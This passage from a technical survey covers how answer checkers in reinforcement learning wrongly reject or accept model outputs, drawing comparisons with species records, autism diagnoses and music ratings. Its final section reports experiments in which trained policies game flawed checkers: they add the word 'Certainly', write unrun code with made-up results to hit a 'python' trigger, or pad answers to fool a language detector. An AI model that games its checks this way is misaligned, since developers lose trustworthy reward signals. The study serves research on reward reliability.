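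The causes of the errors are more informative. The researchers had a language model sort the affected questions into seven classes. The most common cause was natural language in the answer or the reference. Formatting, such as missing whitespace, came second, and notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality, came third. All three are features of how an answer is written. The taxonomy covers only rejected answers, so it doesn't show how often the checker accepts answers with the same features, which is needed to estimate propensities.

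Huang and colleagues measured recall directly. They used GPT-4o to label answers to questions from four math datasets and a general science dataset. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its labels agreed closely with human judgments (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93). The table shows the recall of three rule-based checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
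|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Averaged over the four math datasets, recall is between 0.86 and 0.93, which fits the estimate from *TinyV*. On general science it is between 0.35 and 0.58. A single rate for a pool that mixes the two subjects would be badly wrong for at least one of them, though using a separate rate for each would correct the average for each subject.

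Recall was also lower for models that reason at length than for weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder questions that only strong models solve, which tend to have more complex answers. One correct answer that was rejected was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the reference answer used the symbol for choosing 4 items from n. Another was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4. Recall may therefore fall as a model improves during training, so an estimate made at the start may be too high by the end.

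### Which forms of answer fail

Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* audits four answer checkers without any labeling. It rewrites 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection is an error. Other rewrites deliberately change the meaning to catch false acceptances. The checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in total, and their acceptance rates for equivalent rewrites ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

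| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Rejection rates for particular forms |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation 50.0%, math-mode markup 48.8%, fractions and decimals 19.1% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | Sets 37.5%, whitespace and punctuation 37.2%, delimiters 18.7%, square roots 0.2% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | No rejections, but no verdict on sets or unreduced fractions |
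| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Square roots 35.1%, fractions and decimals 25.4%, whitespace and punctuation 4.4% |

The cascade was right about every equivalent rewrite it judged, and all its failures were crashes. A training run that gives no reward without a verdict would also treat the answers on which the cascade crashed as unconfirmed.

This is the clearest evidence against SCAR for rule-based checkers, because the meaning of the answer stays fixed while its form varies. The checkers also have trouble with different forms. Math-Verify's default setting handles almost every square root but has trouble with punctuation, while the string normalizer has the opposite weakness. Switching checkers would therefore change which correct answers go unconfirmed, as well as how many.

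The 41-point spread overstates how much the checkers differ, though. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle, which for the string normalizer excludes sets and unreduced fractions. It rejects all 2,062 unreduced fractions, and counting them would lower its acceptance rate from 95.2% to 88.8%. The mix of rewrites is also artificial. Half of those given to the default Math-Verify tested whitespace and punctuation, and no policy varies its punctuation that much. The audit shows how propensity depends on form, but it doesn't measure the recall a developer would see in training.

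The differences can be small on real outputs. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B with four rule-based configurations. Exact string matching accepted 24.7% of the answers, and the most flexible configuration accepted 26.3%. For any two configurations, at most 0.83% of groups had an answer whose advantage differed in sign. A small model answering standard questions evidently writes most of its answers in a form that even a crude rule can match. But this comparison can't reveal correct answers that all four configurations miss.

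Human annotators also labeled 5,556 of these outputs, which Xin selected by answer form and by whether the rules agreed. On this sample, a checker that only normalizes whitespace and LaTeX commands correctly classified 95% of fractions but only 60% of answers with a unit written as text. A checker that reads the number correctly classified all the answers with units. Two annotators agreed on all 200 outputs they both labeled, which Xin considers unusual for a task with so many judgment calls.

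Gupta and Joshi cite a within-group correlation of 0.53 from the same paper. Xin computed it without the human labels, so it can't distinguish correct answers that were rejected from answers that were wrong.

Differences in form can bias GRPO only when they occur within a group of answers to the same question. The solution to an inequality is usually a set of numbers, so a checker that handles sets poorly will underrate most correct answers to that question in the same way. But a stray period or a unit can appear in only some of the answers to a question.

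### Language models as checkers, and hard problems

A language model that sees the reference answer is much less sensitive to how an answer is written. Yan and colleagues tested language models as checkers on 2,000 human-labeled outputs. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 97.6% on numbers, 94.0% on expressions, 99.0% on multiple-choice answers and 92.6% on text. They also built a harder set of 1,000 outputs that had split five strong models three to two. GPT-4o did best on this set in 2025, with 72.6%. *AutoVerifier* (2026) has since reached 90.5% on it with a prompted model, 96.2% on the standard set and 86.8% on a science benchmark. These accuracies combine false rejections with false acceptances. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models lean toward accepting wrong answers.

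Accuracy drops when the model has no reference; Llama-4-Scout's fell from 90% to 74% on the standard set. The errors also become much more concentrated on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker without references rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

Those figures come from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, who sampled 15 models' answers to math, knowledge and language-reasoning problems. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often these models solved it, and divided the problems into quarters by difficulty. From each quarter they drew 5,000 correct responses that GPT-4o had judged without seeing the reference answer. For the math problems, they used Math-Verify to determine which responses were correct, then rechecked the ones it rejected using other rule-based checkers and two language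 models that did see the reference answer.

They attribute this to the checker solving the problem itself and comparing answers. On hard problems its own solution is often wrong, so it rejects correct responses that don't match. In a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, they found that the checker had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. This supports their explanation but doesn't account for most of the false rejections.

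Some of the rest may not be ordinary errors. Zhou and colleagues count a response as correct if its final answer matches the reference, but they asked GPT-4o to look for mistakes anywhere in the response. On a hard multiple-choice question, many matching answers are lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, and a careful reader could reject them. GPT-4o therefore probably rejected less than 49.0% of the sound solutions.

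A checker that relies on its own wrong solution can accept wrong answers as well as miss correct ones. Suppose a question has three options and the checker has chosen a wrong one. It rejects every correct response and accepts every response that chooses the same wrong option. If the wrong responses are split evenly between the two wrong options, ρ⁺ is 0.5, recall is 0, and Youden's index J is −0.5.

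Zhou and colleagues found signs of this on hard language-reasoning problems, where balanced accuracy (the average of the acceptance rate for correct responses and the rejection rate for wrong ones) fell below 0.5. J equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so it was negative on these problems. On hard math problems, which have many possible wrong answers, balanced accuracy leveled off around 0.65, or a J of about 0.3.

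GPT-4o is an old model, and current models can solve many of the problems in that hardest quarter. But the two models with extended reasoning that Zhou and colleagues tested still recognized correct responses less often on harder problems. A better checker would probably still miss correct responses, but on harder problems, where a developer of a strong policy most needs rewards.

### Correct answers that no reference contains

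Some correct answers differ from the reference only in form. A better parser can handle a stray period, and a small language model can convert degrees to radians. Other correct answers differ in substance, meaning that no rewriting can turn them into the reference. For example, a question that asks for any number with a certain property may have many correct answers, while the dataset stores one. A proof can also use a different argument from the stored one, and a new result does not appear in any reference.

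The audits of rule-based checkers provide almost no evidence about correct answers that aren't equivalent to the reference, because they all use the reference to decide which answers are correct. The two models in the *TinyV* audit compared answers with it, as did GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' study, and Xin's rewrites start from it. Yan and colleagues excluded proofs and open-ended questions. A recall of 0.93 therefore means that the checker accepts 93% of the answers that are equivalent to the reference. Its recall over all correct answers is lower if the question has other correct answers.

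Some evidence suggests that references are incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels. On closer inspection, 16.4% were correct, because either the stored reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The figure covers both causes, so it doesn't show how common either one is. The questions were also chosen because their answers can be checked, and the share could be much larger for research problems or essays.

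This gap in the evidence affects the choice of remedy. A developer can measure the propensity of unreduced fractions by writing some and running the checker, but no one can write a representative sample of the correct proofs that reviewers would miss, because that would require recognizing those proofs as correct.

### How far to trust the confirmed outputs

Most of the corrections for hidden positives use the short identity g = ep. A checker that also accepts wrong outputs, at a rate ρ⁺, needs the full version,

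g = ep + ρ⁺(1 − p),

with every term depending on x. The correct share of the confirmed outputs is then

ep / (ep + ρ⁺(1 − p)).

As with Math-Verify, precision depends on how often the policy is right. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a blinded human audit of a checker for scientific computing tasks. On 200 cases, about half of them valid, the checker made two false acceptances and two false rejections, so e is 0.98 and ρ⁺ is 0.02. Its precision would be 98% at a policy success rate of 50%, 72% at 5%, and 33% at 1%. According to the paper, the errors are concentrated at numerical tolerances and geometric equivalence, but four errors are too few to establish a pattern. Two false acceptances in about 100 invalid cases are consistent with an underlying rate of 0.2% to 7%.

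Numerical tolerance causes a more clear-cut error in Xin's audit of rewrites. The cascade accepts a number if it is within 0.01% of the reference. It accepted 16.0% of 1,287 answers that were off by one, rejecting all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepting all of them otherwise. For answers within the tolerance, e and ρ⁺ are both 1, so g is 1 whatever p is, and the verdict gives no information about whether the answer is exactly right.

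A small set of unit tests can accept wrong programs. The original MBPP collection of Python problems has about 3 tests per task, and the extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, close to half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests had real bugs. The others may have failed because of defects in the extra tests or requirements that the task never stated, so stricter tests can also create hidden positives by rejecting correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case, in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

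These false acceptances are also systematic, because an incorrect program that passes three weak tests will pass them every time. Before training, the researchers sampled 16 solutions per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted where false acceptances would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

When the checker is a language model without reference answers, ρ⁺ depends heavily on which model wrote the output. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Stronger models make fewer obvious slips, such as contradicting themselves, and their mistakes fit into otherwise coherent solutions. If half the solutions in a batch from Qwen3-32B were correct, only about 55% of the confirmed ones would be correct even if the checker accepted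 every correct solution, which is hardly enough to treat them as trusted positives.

Right answers reached by wrong reasoning are a different problem, because whether they count as errors depends on what the developer wants. Suppose a policy can solve 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will get 55% right, and 27% of the confirmed outputs will be guesses. Gupta and Joshi treat a correct answer with flawed steps as a false acceptance if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. They also describe models that were asked for a general rule but listed the correct label for each example instead. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Audits that judge correctness only by the final answer can't detect these cases.

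False acceptances do the most damage where propensities are low. With exact propensity weights, the corrected score becomes

g/e = p + (ρ⁺/e)(1 − p).

In the running example, suppose the checker also accepted 2% of the wrong answers of each form. Standard answers would score 0.51 and unusual ones 0.55, instead of 0.50 for both. If the propensity of unusual answers were 0.05 instead of 0.20, their score would rise to 0.70, because each confirmed unusual answer, including the wrong ones, would have a weight of 20. The confirmation rate would also no longer be a lower bound on the share of correct outputs. At a ρ⁺ of 0.10, 10% of outputs could be confirmed even if every output were wrong.

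### Where SCAR is a reasonable approximation

For rule-based answer checkers, SCAR does not hold whenever the policy varies the form of its answers. With the default Math-Verify, the propensity was 0.63 for whitespace and punctuation rewrites and almost 1 for square roots. Repairing the checker is often the best remedy. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of this configuration's failures on forms it is supposed to handle, and fixing those failures would raise its acceptance of equivalent rewrites from 79.9% to about 98.6%. SCAR would then be a fair approximation for short mathematical answers, but probably not for science questions with answers in words.

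Unit tests run a program instead of comparing its text, so correct programs that behave identically get the same verdict even if they are written differently. This removes most of the bias toward particular forms. The main weakness of tests that cover too few cases is that they accept incorrect programs, which a correction for hidden positives can't fix. Strict tests may violate SCAR by rejecting correct programs that handle an unspecified case differently, but none of the audits measured how often this happens.

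A language model that checks answers against a reference comes closest to satisfying SCAR across forms of answer, although it also accepts some wrong answers. Without a reference, SCAR fails because the propensity varies with difficulty. Taken at face value, Zhou and colleagues' figures give a propensity of 0.51 for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.99 for the easiest. A developer could estimate a separate propensity for each level of difficulty, but that wouldn't help on questions where the checker chooses its own wrong answer over the correct one.

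There is no comparable evidence about human reviewers, because people only supplied the correct labels in these audits. It is plausible that reviewers approve the proofs that are easiest to follow, and that these differ in substance from those they leave unconfirmed, but none of the audits tested this.

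## How corrections fared in fields where positives were selected

None of the checker audits covered human reviewers, but other fields have studied for decades how people and circumstances affect which positives are selected. The table lists three cases in which researchers later obtained something close to the truth.

| Field | A positive | What selects the recorded positives | Source of the truth |
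|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology | A site where a species lives | Where collectors travel | Separate surveys of presence and absence |
| Medicine | A child with autism | Whether the diagnosis comes before the records end | Records of children past the age of nine |
| Recommendation | A song that a user likes | Which songs the user hears and rates | Ratings of random songs |

### Species records near roads and towns

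Museums and herbaria hold records of where people found a species, but seldom of where they looked and found nothing. To map the species' habitat, ecologists compare these records with *background* points, usually a random sample of the whole region. The background points correspond to the unlabeled sample in the case-control scheme. Collectors favor places they can reach easily, so the records cluster near roads and towns. *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* (Phillips, Dudík and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of roads that follow ridges, which would lead a model to predict that the species prefers ridges.

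Their remedy leaves the records alone and changes the background, so that both have the same bias. Let f(x) be the share of sites with features x, p(x) the chance that the species lives at such a site, and e(x) the chance that a collector goes there. Presence records are then distributed in proportion to e(x) · p(x) · f(x), and the biased background in proportion to e(x) · f(x). The ratio of the two is p(x) times a constant. A classifier that separates records from background estimates

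1 / (1 + r/p(x)),

where r is another constant. This is not the probability of presence, but it rises with it, so the ranking is right. The argument assumes that, among sites with the same features, collectors are no more likely to visit those where the species lives.

Nobody has a list of all the places collectors visited. Phillips and colleagues instead use the sites of all records for similar species, such as every bird record in Ontario, and call this *target-group background*. They tested it on 226 species in six regions, with a median of 57 records per species. Independent surveys had recorded each species as present or absent at between 102 and 19,120 sites. The table gives the average AUC on these surveys for four modeling methods.

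| Method | Random background | Target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted regression trees | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| Maxent (maximum entropy) | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Adaptive regression splines | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Generalized additive models | 0.699 | 0.737 |

The choice of background had a slightly larger effect than the choice of method. Some species gained much more than average. Ontario's records come mostly from its populous south, but the golden-crowned kinglet lives across the province. Replacing the random background raised Maxent's AUC for this bird from 0.34 to 0.84. With the random background, the model had ranked sites worse than chance because it had largely learned where people look for birds.

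Most of the surveys covered much the same kinds of places as the records, so part of the gain may come from fitting the models to the conditions of the test. For the three regression methods, the gain followed the similarity between survey sites and recorded sites more closely than the bias in the records, although the reverse was true for Maxent. For plants in the Australian Wet Tropics, where the records were clearly biased but the surveys covered different conditions, the AUC barely changed. This is discouraging for reward models, because the developer most wants better scores for the kinds of output that the checker seldom confirms.

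With human reviewers, the background with the right bias is the set of outputs they examined. Suppose the checker in the running example is a team that opens 90% of the standard answers and 20% of the unusual ones, and correctly judges every answer it opens. The team opens 540 standard answers and approves 270, and it opens 80 unusual answers and approves 40. The approval rate among the opened answers is 50% for both forms. To calculate this, the developer needs only a log of what the reviewers opened, not a propensity model.

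Such a log also contains verified wrong outputs, which a reviewer opened and rejected. Phillips and colleagues compared data with and without verified absences by simulating a species in Ontario, with sampling up to 100 times as intense in the south as in the north. Models trained on presences and absences from the visited sites stayed close to the truth at every level of bias, while those trained on presences and a random background quickly became inaccurate. A team loses this advantage if it stores "rejected after a check" and "never checked" under the same label.

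The log does not show errors that reviewers make after opening an output. A rule-based checker examines every output, so all its errors are of this kind. Ecologists face the same problem when an observer visits a site and overlooks the species. *Presence-only modeling using MAXENT* (2013) therefore lists as one condition for reliable inference that the chance of detection must not vary with the features that determine where the species occurs.

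Confirmed outputs for other questions can be a poor target group. Suppose that only a quarter of answers in an unusual form are correct, on every question. Confirmed answers to the other questions would then include too few unusual forms, because of both the checker's bias and the policy's mistakes. Using them as background would remove both effects, and the reward model would score unusual and standard forms equally when it should prefer the standard one. The method works for birds because species differ in habitat while the observers follow the same roads.

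Phillips and colleagues also tried fitting a model of survey effort and drawing background points from its predictions. Information about the selection was valuable here, but in preliminary tests on some of the species, modeling it clearly did worse than using the recorded sites directly. One plausible reason, which they mention, is that the extra model adds errors of its own.

They also scored Maxent without the surveyed absences, by how well it separated the surveyed presences from random sites. On this proxy AUC, the target-group version scored 0.717 and the random-background version 0.820. When they used the absences, the target-group version scored higher. Proxy AUC therefore ranked the two versions wrongly on real data, and an ecologist without surveyed absences would have rejected the better model.

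### Relative probabilities and the missing level

Matching the background corrects the ranking of sites but does not determine the overall probability of presence. If a species is twice as likely to live in forest as in grassland, the true probabilities could be 80% and 40%, or 20% and 10%, and the presence records would look the same. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, say that estimating absolute probabilities from such data is ill-defined unless the researcher adds an assumption. They also found that an established method often gave unreliable estimates even when its stated conditions held.

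Economists studied this problem under the name *contaminated controls*. In *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls*, Imbens and Lancaster (1993) consider a researcher who has a sample of unemployed people and a random sample of the population that doesn't record employment status. The second sample is contaminated because it also includes some unemployed people. Under SCAR, the two samples together determine p(x)/π for every x. This ratio gives relative probabilities, but absolute probabilities also require either the class prior π or a formula for p(x).

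In principle, a logistic formula can determine the absolute level of the probabilities, because the curve flattens as they approach 1. But the flattening can be very hard to detect. If one step in a feature multiplies the odds by 2.72, the probability rises 2.67-fold from a starting point of 1% and 2.71-fold from a starting point of 0.1%. A tenfold difference in level changes this ratio by less than 2%, so even a small departure from the logistic shape could badly mislead the researcher.

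Imbens and Lancaster measured how much knowing π helped in three simulated designs, each with 200 datasets of 400 observations. Their estimator failed to converge on 11, 2 and 19 of the datasets in the three designs when π was unknown, but always converged when π was known. In the first design, knowing π cut the typical spread of the estimated intercept from 0.66 to 0.06 and that of the two slopes from about 0.31 to 0.17. Because the slopes determine the ranking, while the intercept sets only the level, outside knowledge of π can also improve the ranking when data is limited and the formula is fixed.

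The choice of estimator also mattered. An alternative that Steinberg and Cardell proposed in 1991 also uses the true π, but it failed on 9, 27 and 0 of the datasets. In the first design, its slopes were as widely scattered as those of the estimator that was not given π. Its formula is the unbiased risk with the logarithmic loss, and it appeared more than two decades before du Plessis and colleagues introduced that risk to machine learning. It fails because the estimated probability can exceed 1, and then the loss has no minimum.

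Here this happens by chance, rather than because of selection as in the running example. Imbens and Lancaster work out a case with 50 labeled positives, 50 unlabeled observations, a class prior of 90% and a yes-or-no feature that has no effect. The estimate has no finite solution about 36% of the time, and 12% of the time with 500 observations of each kind. With 500 of each and a prior of 80%, the chance is below 1%. A policy that is usually right therefore makes the plain unbiased risk unstable even when the checker satisfies SCAR.

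Knowing π also lets one estimate precision and recall without verified negatives, as *Plotting receiver operating characteristic and precision–recall curves from presence and background data* explains for species models. Recall is estimated as the share of recorded positives that a model accepts, and precision as π times recall, divided by the share of all examples that it accepts. Both estimates become unreliable when the recorded positives were selected. In the running example, a filter that keeps only standard answers would appear to have a recall of 270/310 = 87% and a precision of 0.5 × 0.87/0.6 = 73%, but its true recall is 60% and its true precision is 50%.

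### Diagnoses that come after the records end

Diagnosed patients are rarely representative of everyone who has the disease, because doctors recognize some cases sooner than others and a study can only count the diagnoses made before its records end. In the simulations by Weng and Engelhard described earlier, the unbiased risk recovered little of the accuracy lost to this selection. Their paper also tests two kinds of outside information about the selection.

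The first is a list of the features that affect when a patient gets a diagnosis. They gave it to the SAR-EM algorithm, which then lets the propensity depend on those features alone. The second is the date of each diagnosis. A *mixture cure model* uses the dates to estimate both whether a patient has the disease and how long a diagnosis would take. If T is the time of diagnosis and C the time when the records end, the propensity is

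e(x) = P(T < C | y = 1, x).

The table gives the AUC for each approach. In the last row, the patients and their diabetes status are real, and only the timing of the diagnoses is artificial.

| Data | Undiagnosed counted as healthy | SAR-EM, all features | SAR-EM, correct features only | Diagnosis dates, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline simulation | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 80% of the ill undiagnosed | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
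| Diagnosis unrelated to features | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Length of records also depends on features | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Diabetes patients | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The two SAR-EM columns use the same algorithm on the same data. In the baseline, specifying which two of the four features influenced diagnosis raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.90, the same as that of a model trained on the true disease status. No change of estimator in these fields made a comparable difference.

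Without the list, modeling the propensity was usually much worse than ignoring the problem. The worst result, 0.24, came in the simulation where SCAR held and the ranking needed no correction. Weng and Engelhard attribute these failures to the two halves of the model swapping roles. The propensity half learns directly from the recorded diagnoses and converges quickly, and it often learns the pattern that the disease half should learn. ImplicitRM, which adapts recommender methods to reward models, likewise gives both of its networks every feature. The fourth row shows that the unrestricted version sometimes works, but the developer could not tell from the verdicts when it does.

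Dates are a partial substitute for the list. Correcting with them came close to the best result in the baseline but did worse than no correction in two of the simulations. It also requires records that continue until new diagnoses have nearly stopped, because otherwise the model can't separate sick patients who haven't been diagnosed yet from healthy ones.

The diabetes data also include a case where correction was unnecessary. When the patients at highest risk were diagnosed first, plain logistic regression, the unbiased risk and SAR-EM with the correct features all scored 0.80. Correction may also be unnecessary for the reviewer who approves only the clearest proofs.

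Weng and Engelhard then used real autism diagnoses from the records of Duke University's health system. They represented each child by demographic details and 256 numbers summarizing the medical codes from before age two. They cut the records off at December 2022, when only 1.28% of 33,137 children had a diagnosis. They tested on children whose full records continued past age nine and counted those still undiagnosed as not autistic.

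Nobody knew which of the 256 numbers influence when a child is diagnosed, so listing those features was not an option. A neural network that used the diagnosis dates ranked the children best, while a mixture cure model with a rigid formula did poorly. Every PU method beat a logistic regression that counted undiagnosed children as negative, but the PU methods used neural networks, so some of their advantage may have come from the more flexible model. The labels used as ground truth are only approximate, because some people are diagnosed with autism only as adults. Children who stay with one health system for nine years may also differ from those who leave.

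The estimated propensities in *PUe* raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.6 points on handwritten digits, where Wang and colleagues had created the selection of positives themselves, but by much less on real brain scans.

### Songs that users never heard

A user who has never clicked on a song may dislike it or may never have come across it. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, treat the probability of a click as the probability of exposure times the probability that the user likes the item, which is again g = ep. They use the same loss as Bekker and colleagues, with exposure probabilities as the propensities.

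For their test on real data, Saito and colleagues used ratings from a Yahoo music service with 15,400 users and 1,000 songs. The training ratings came from ordinary use of the service. For the test ratings, 5,400 users each rated ten random songs, as *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes. The researchers counted ratings of four or five stars as positive and hid the rest of the training ratings.

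The data did not record which songs each user had heard, so the researchers guessed each song's exposure probability by taking the square root of the ratio of its clicks to the most popular song's clicks. A song with 1% of the top song's clicks has an exposure probability of 0.10, so each of its clicks counts ten times. The guess is crude, since a song may also have few clicks because few people like it. Still, the method beat exposure matrix factorization, an older approach that estimates exposure but doesn't correct for it in this way, by 20.4% on a standard measure of the top five places in each user's ranking.

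For the less popular half of the songs, the gain over the best alternative was 11.8%. But the older approach was better at choosing the single top song among them, and Saito and colleagues suspect that the crude propensities were the cause. Choosing the top item matters to a developer who uses a reward model to keep one output out of many.

In a second experiment they generated artificial clicks from film ratings, so they knew the true propensities. The weighted model beat the unweighted one at every level of exposure bias, but its lead was small when the bias was severe. The reason is noise. One example contributes to the variance of the estimated loss in proportion to

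p(x) · (1/e(x) − p(x)).

In the running example, this variance is 0.31 for standard answers and 2.25 for unusual ones, about seven times as much. Saito and colleagues reduce the noise by *clipping*, which raises every propensity below some minimum to that minimum. If the developer set the minimum at 0.40, the variance for unusual answers would fall to a quarter of its value, but their score would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. Clipping therefore brings back part of the bias for the outputs that the checker confirms least often.

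Correction mostly helped in later tests too. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) compared methods on the Yahoo ratings, a small set of coat ratings and KuaiRec, a nearly complete record of 1,411 users' reactions to 3,327 videos. Most methods that correct for selection or noisy ratings did better than an uncorrected model.

It is less clear how much these scores mean for actual recommendations. Each user in the Yahoo test has ten random songs, so the top five are half the list, whereas a real service picks five songs from the whole catalog, here the top 0.5%. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) used KuaiRec, which has complete user reactions, to test whether success on a few random items predicts success on the full catalog. The correlation was poor for short recommendation lists, such as 30 videos out of 3,327.

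The same gap exists between the outputs in a random audit and those a reward model selects. If the developer keeps the best-scoring output out of every 64, an audit of 100 random outputs contains only one or two of the kind that would be kept. The audit can estimate the average propensity well and still leave errors among the top-scoring outputs almost unexamined. The developer should therefore also re-check some of the highest-scoring outputs and record their higher chance of being chosen for the audit.

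Randomly exposed examples can also be used for training, as can the randomly re-checked outputs for a reward model. *ConAlign* (2026) trains on half of its randomly exposed examples and 70% of the ordinary ones, and holds back part of both for testing.

### Fraud detection and simulated selection

In fraud detection, confirmed frauds are the positives, and all other transactions are unlabeled because some may be undiscovered frauds. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski give this as an example of PU data, but their experiments simulate the selection. They took 13 standard datasets and an artificial one, and made the labels depend on the two features with the largest variance.

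Treating unlabeled examples as negative stayed competitive on AUC, especially when most positives were labeled. Methods that first split the unlabeled examples into two clusters did better mainly on accuracy and F1, which depend on the cutoff. This is expected in theory when the selection is mild enough to preserve most of the ranking.

Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski also added synthetic positives using SMOTE, which interpolates between neighboring positive examples. This raised the AUC of the clustering method in 69% of the experiments. For the method that counts unlabeled examples as negative, it raised the AUC in 16% and lowered it in 32%. Interpolating between confirmed frauds can produce more examples of familiar schemes but is unlikely to produce a scheme that no investigator has caught. The same limit would apply to reward models for correct answers that the checker never confirms.

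PU studies commonly simulate how positives are selected for labeling, often choosing them completely at random. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists contaminated controls and species records among the applications of its method. The method uses a small transformer, trained on synthetic PU datasets, that can classify a new dataset without further training. On 20 datasets it had a higher average AUC than four standard methods, but the labeled positives were a random sample, so the result is no evidence of how well the method works on species records from collectors who stay near roads.

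### Populations that do not react to the model

Publishing a map of a species' range does not change where the species lives, nor does predicting autism change whether a child has it. Recommendation is an intermediate case, because the service's suggestions change which songs people hear, and therefore the propensities, but change people's taste much less. Training a policy on a reward model's scores changes the outputs themselves, and with them the class prior, the propensities and the mix of outputs within each category.

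Information about the selection goes out of date when the policy changes. Ecologists can combine haphazard records with a structured survey to model the bias, as *Observation models for different types of usage data* recommends, and the survey remains useful as long as habitats and collectors' habits stay roughly the same. In the running example, suppose the unusual answers are again 80 decimals, which the checker confirms when correct, and 320 fractions, which it never confirms. If the policy stops writing the fractions and writes 400 such decimals instead, half of them correct, the propensity of unusual answers rises from 0.20 to 1 even though the checker has not changed.

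A developer who keeps the old weight of 5 would then score all 400 answers far too high. Phillips and colleagues tested models within one region under a fixed climate, and they similarly caution that the results may not hold for a future climate or for a species that invades new territory.

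## Whether the bias reaches the trained policy

Training changes what a policy writes, so the policy may stop producing the kinds of correct answer that its checker misses. The bias would then only slow training for a while. But a biased reward could also leave the policy less accurate, or teach it a preference that does harm on other questions.

### Injected errors on long sums

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added controlled errors to a perfect checker and measured what policies learned from it. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the answer, so they could track the *oracle reward*, the average reward a perfect checker would have given the same outputs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new sums per step and four outputs per sum.

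Some of the injected errors were random, and others depended on a property of the output. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 500 new sums. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| The checker's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
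| Rejects correct answers that contain no displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections are not always worse than random ones. They lowered Qwen's score by half a point at most. For OLMo, rejecting a random half of the correct answers did more damage than either formula rule. A policy can learn to avoid triggering a rule about displayed formulas, whereas random errors take away the same share of its rewards at every step, whatever it writes.

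Egashira and colleagues classify false rejections as a delay, meaning the policy learns more slowly but eventually reaches a similar level. For OLMo, this is partly an extrapolation, because two of its runs were still about 9 and 14 points behind when training stopped.

In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Both policies still learned to add, but after a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, and the detector failed to classify the padded answers as English.

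This kind of escape requires a few confirmed outputs to start from. If 20% of the early outputs were correct and 1% of those got past the English rule, training with 256 outputs per step would produce about one confirmed output every two steps. That can be enough, because only confirmed outputs earn a reward.

### Why some false acceptances do more damage

The checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every output by about step 50. The rewards within each group were nearly all equal by then, and accuracy stopped improving. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policies opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, so their accuracy also stalled at a middling level. With "python" as the trigger, they wrote code, which nothing executed, and made up its output. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637.

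Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t,

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y),

where S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, the sum runs over that set, and A*(y) is the advantage that output y would get from a perfect checker. In a group of four with two correct outputs, the true advantages are +1 and −1. A word that appears in both correct outputs and one wrong one has C = (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, and a word that appears only in one wrong output has C = −1.

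They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. The table shows four of these runs.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
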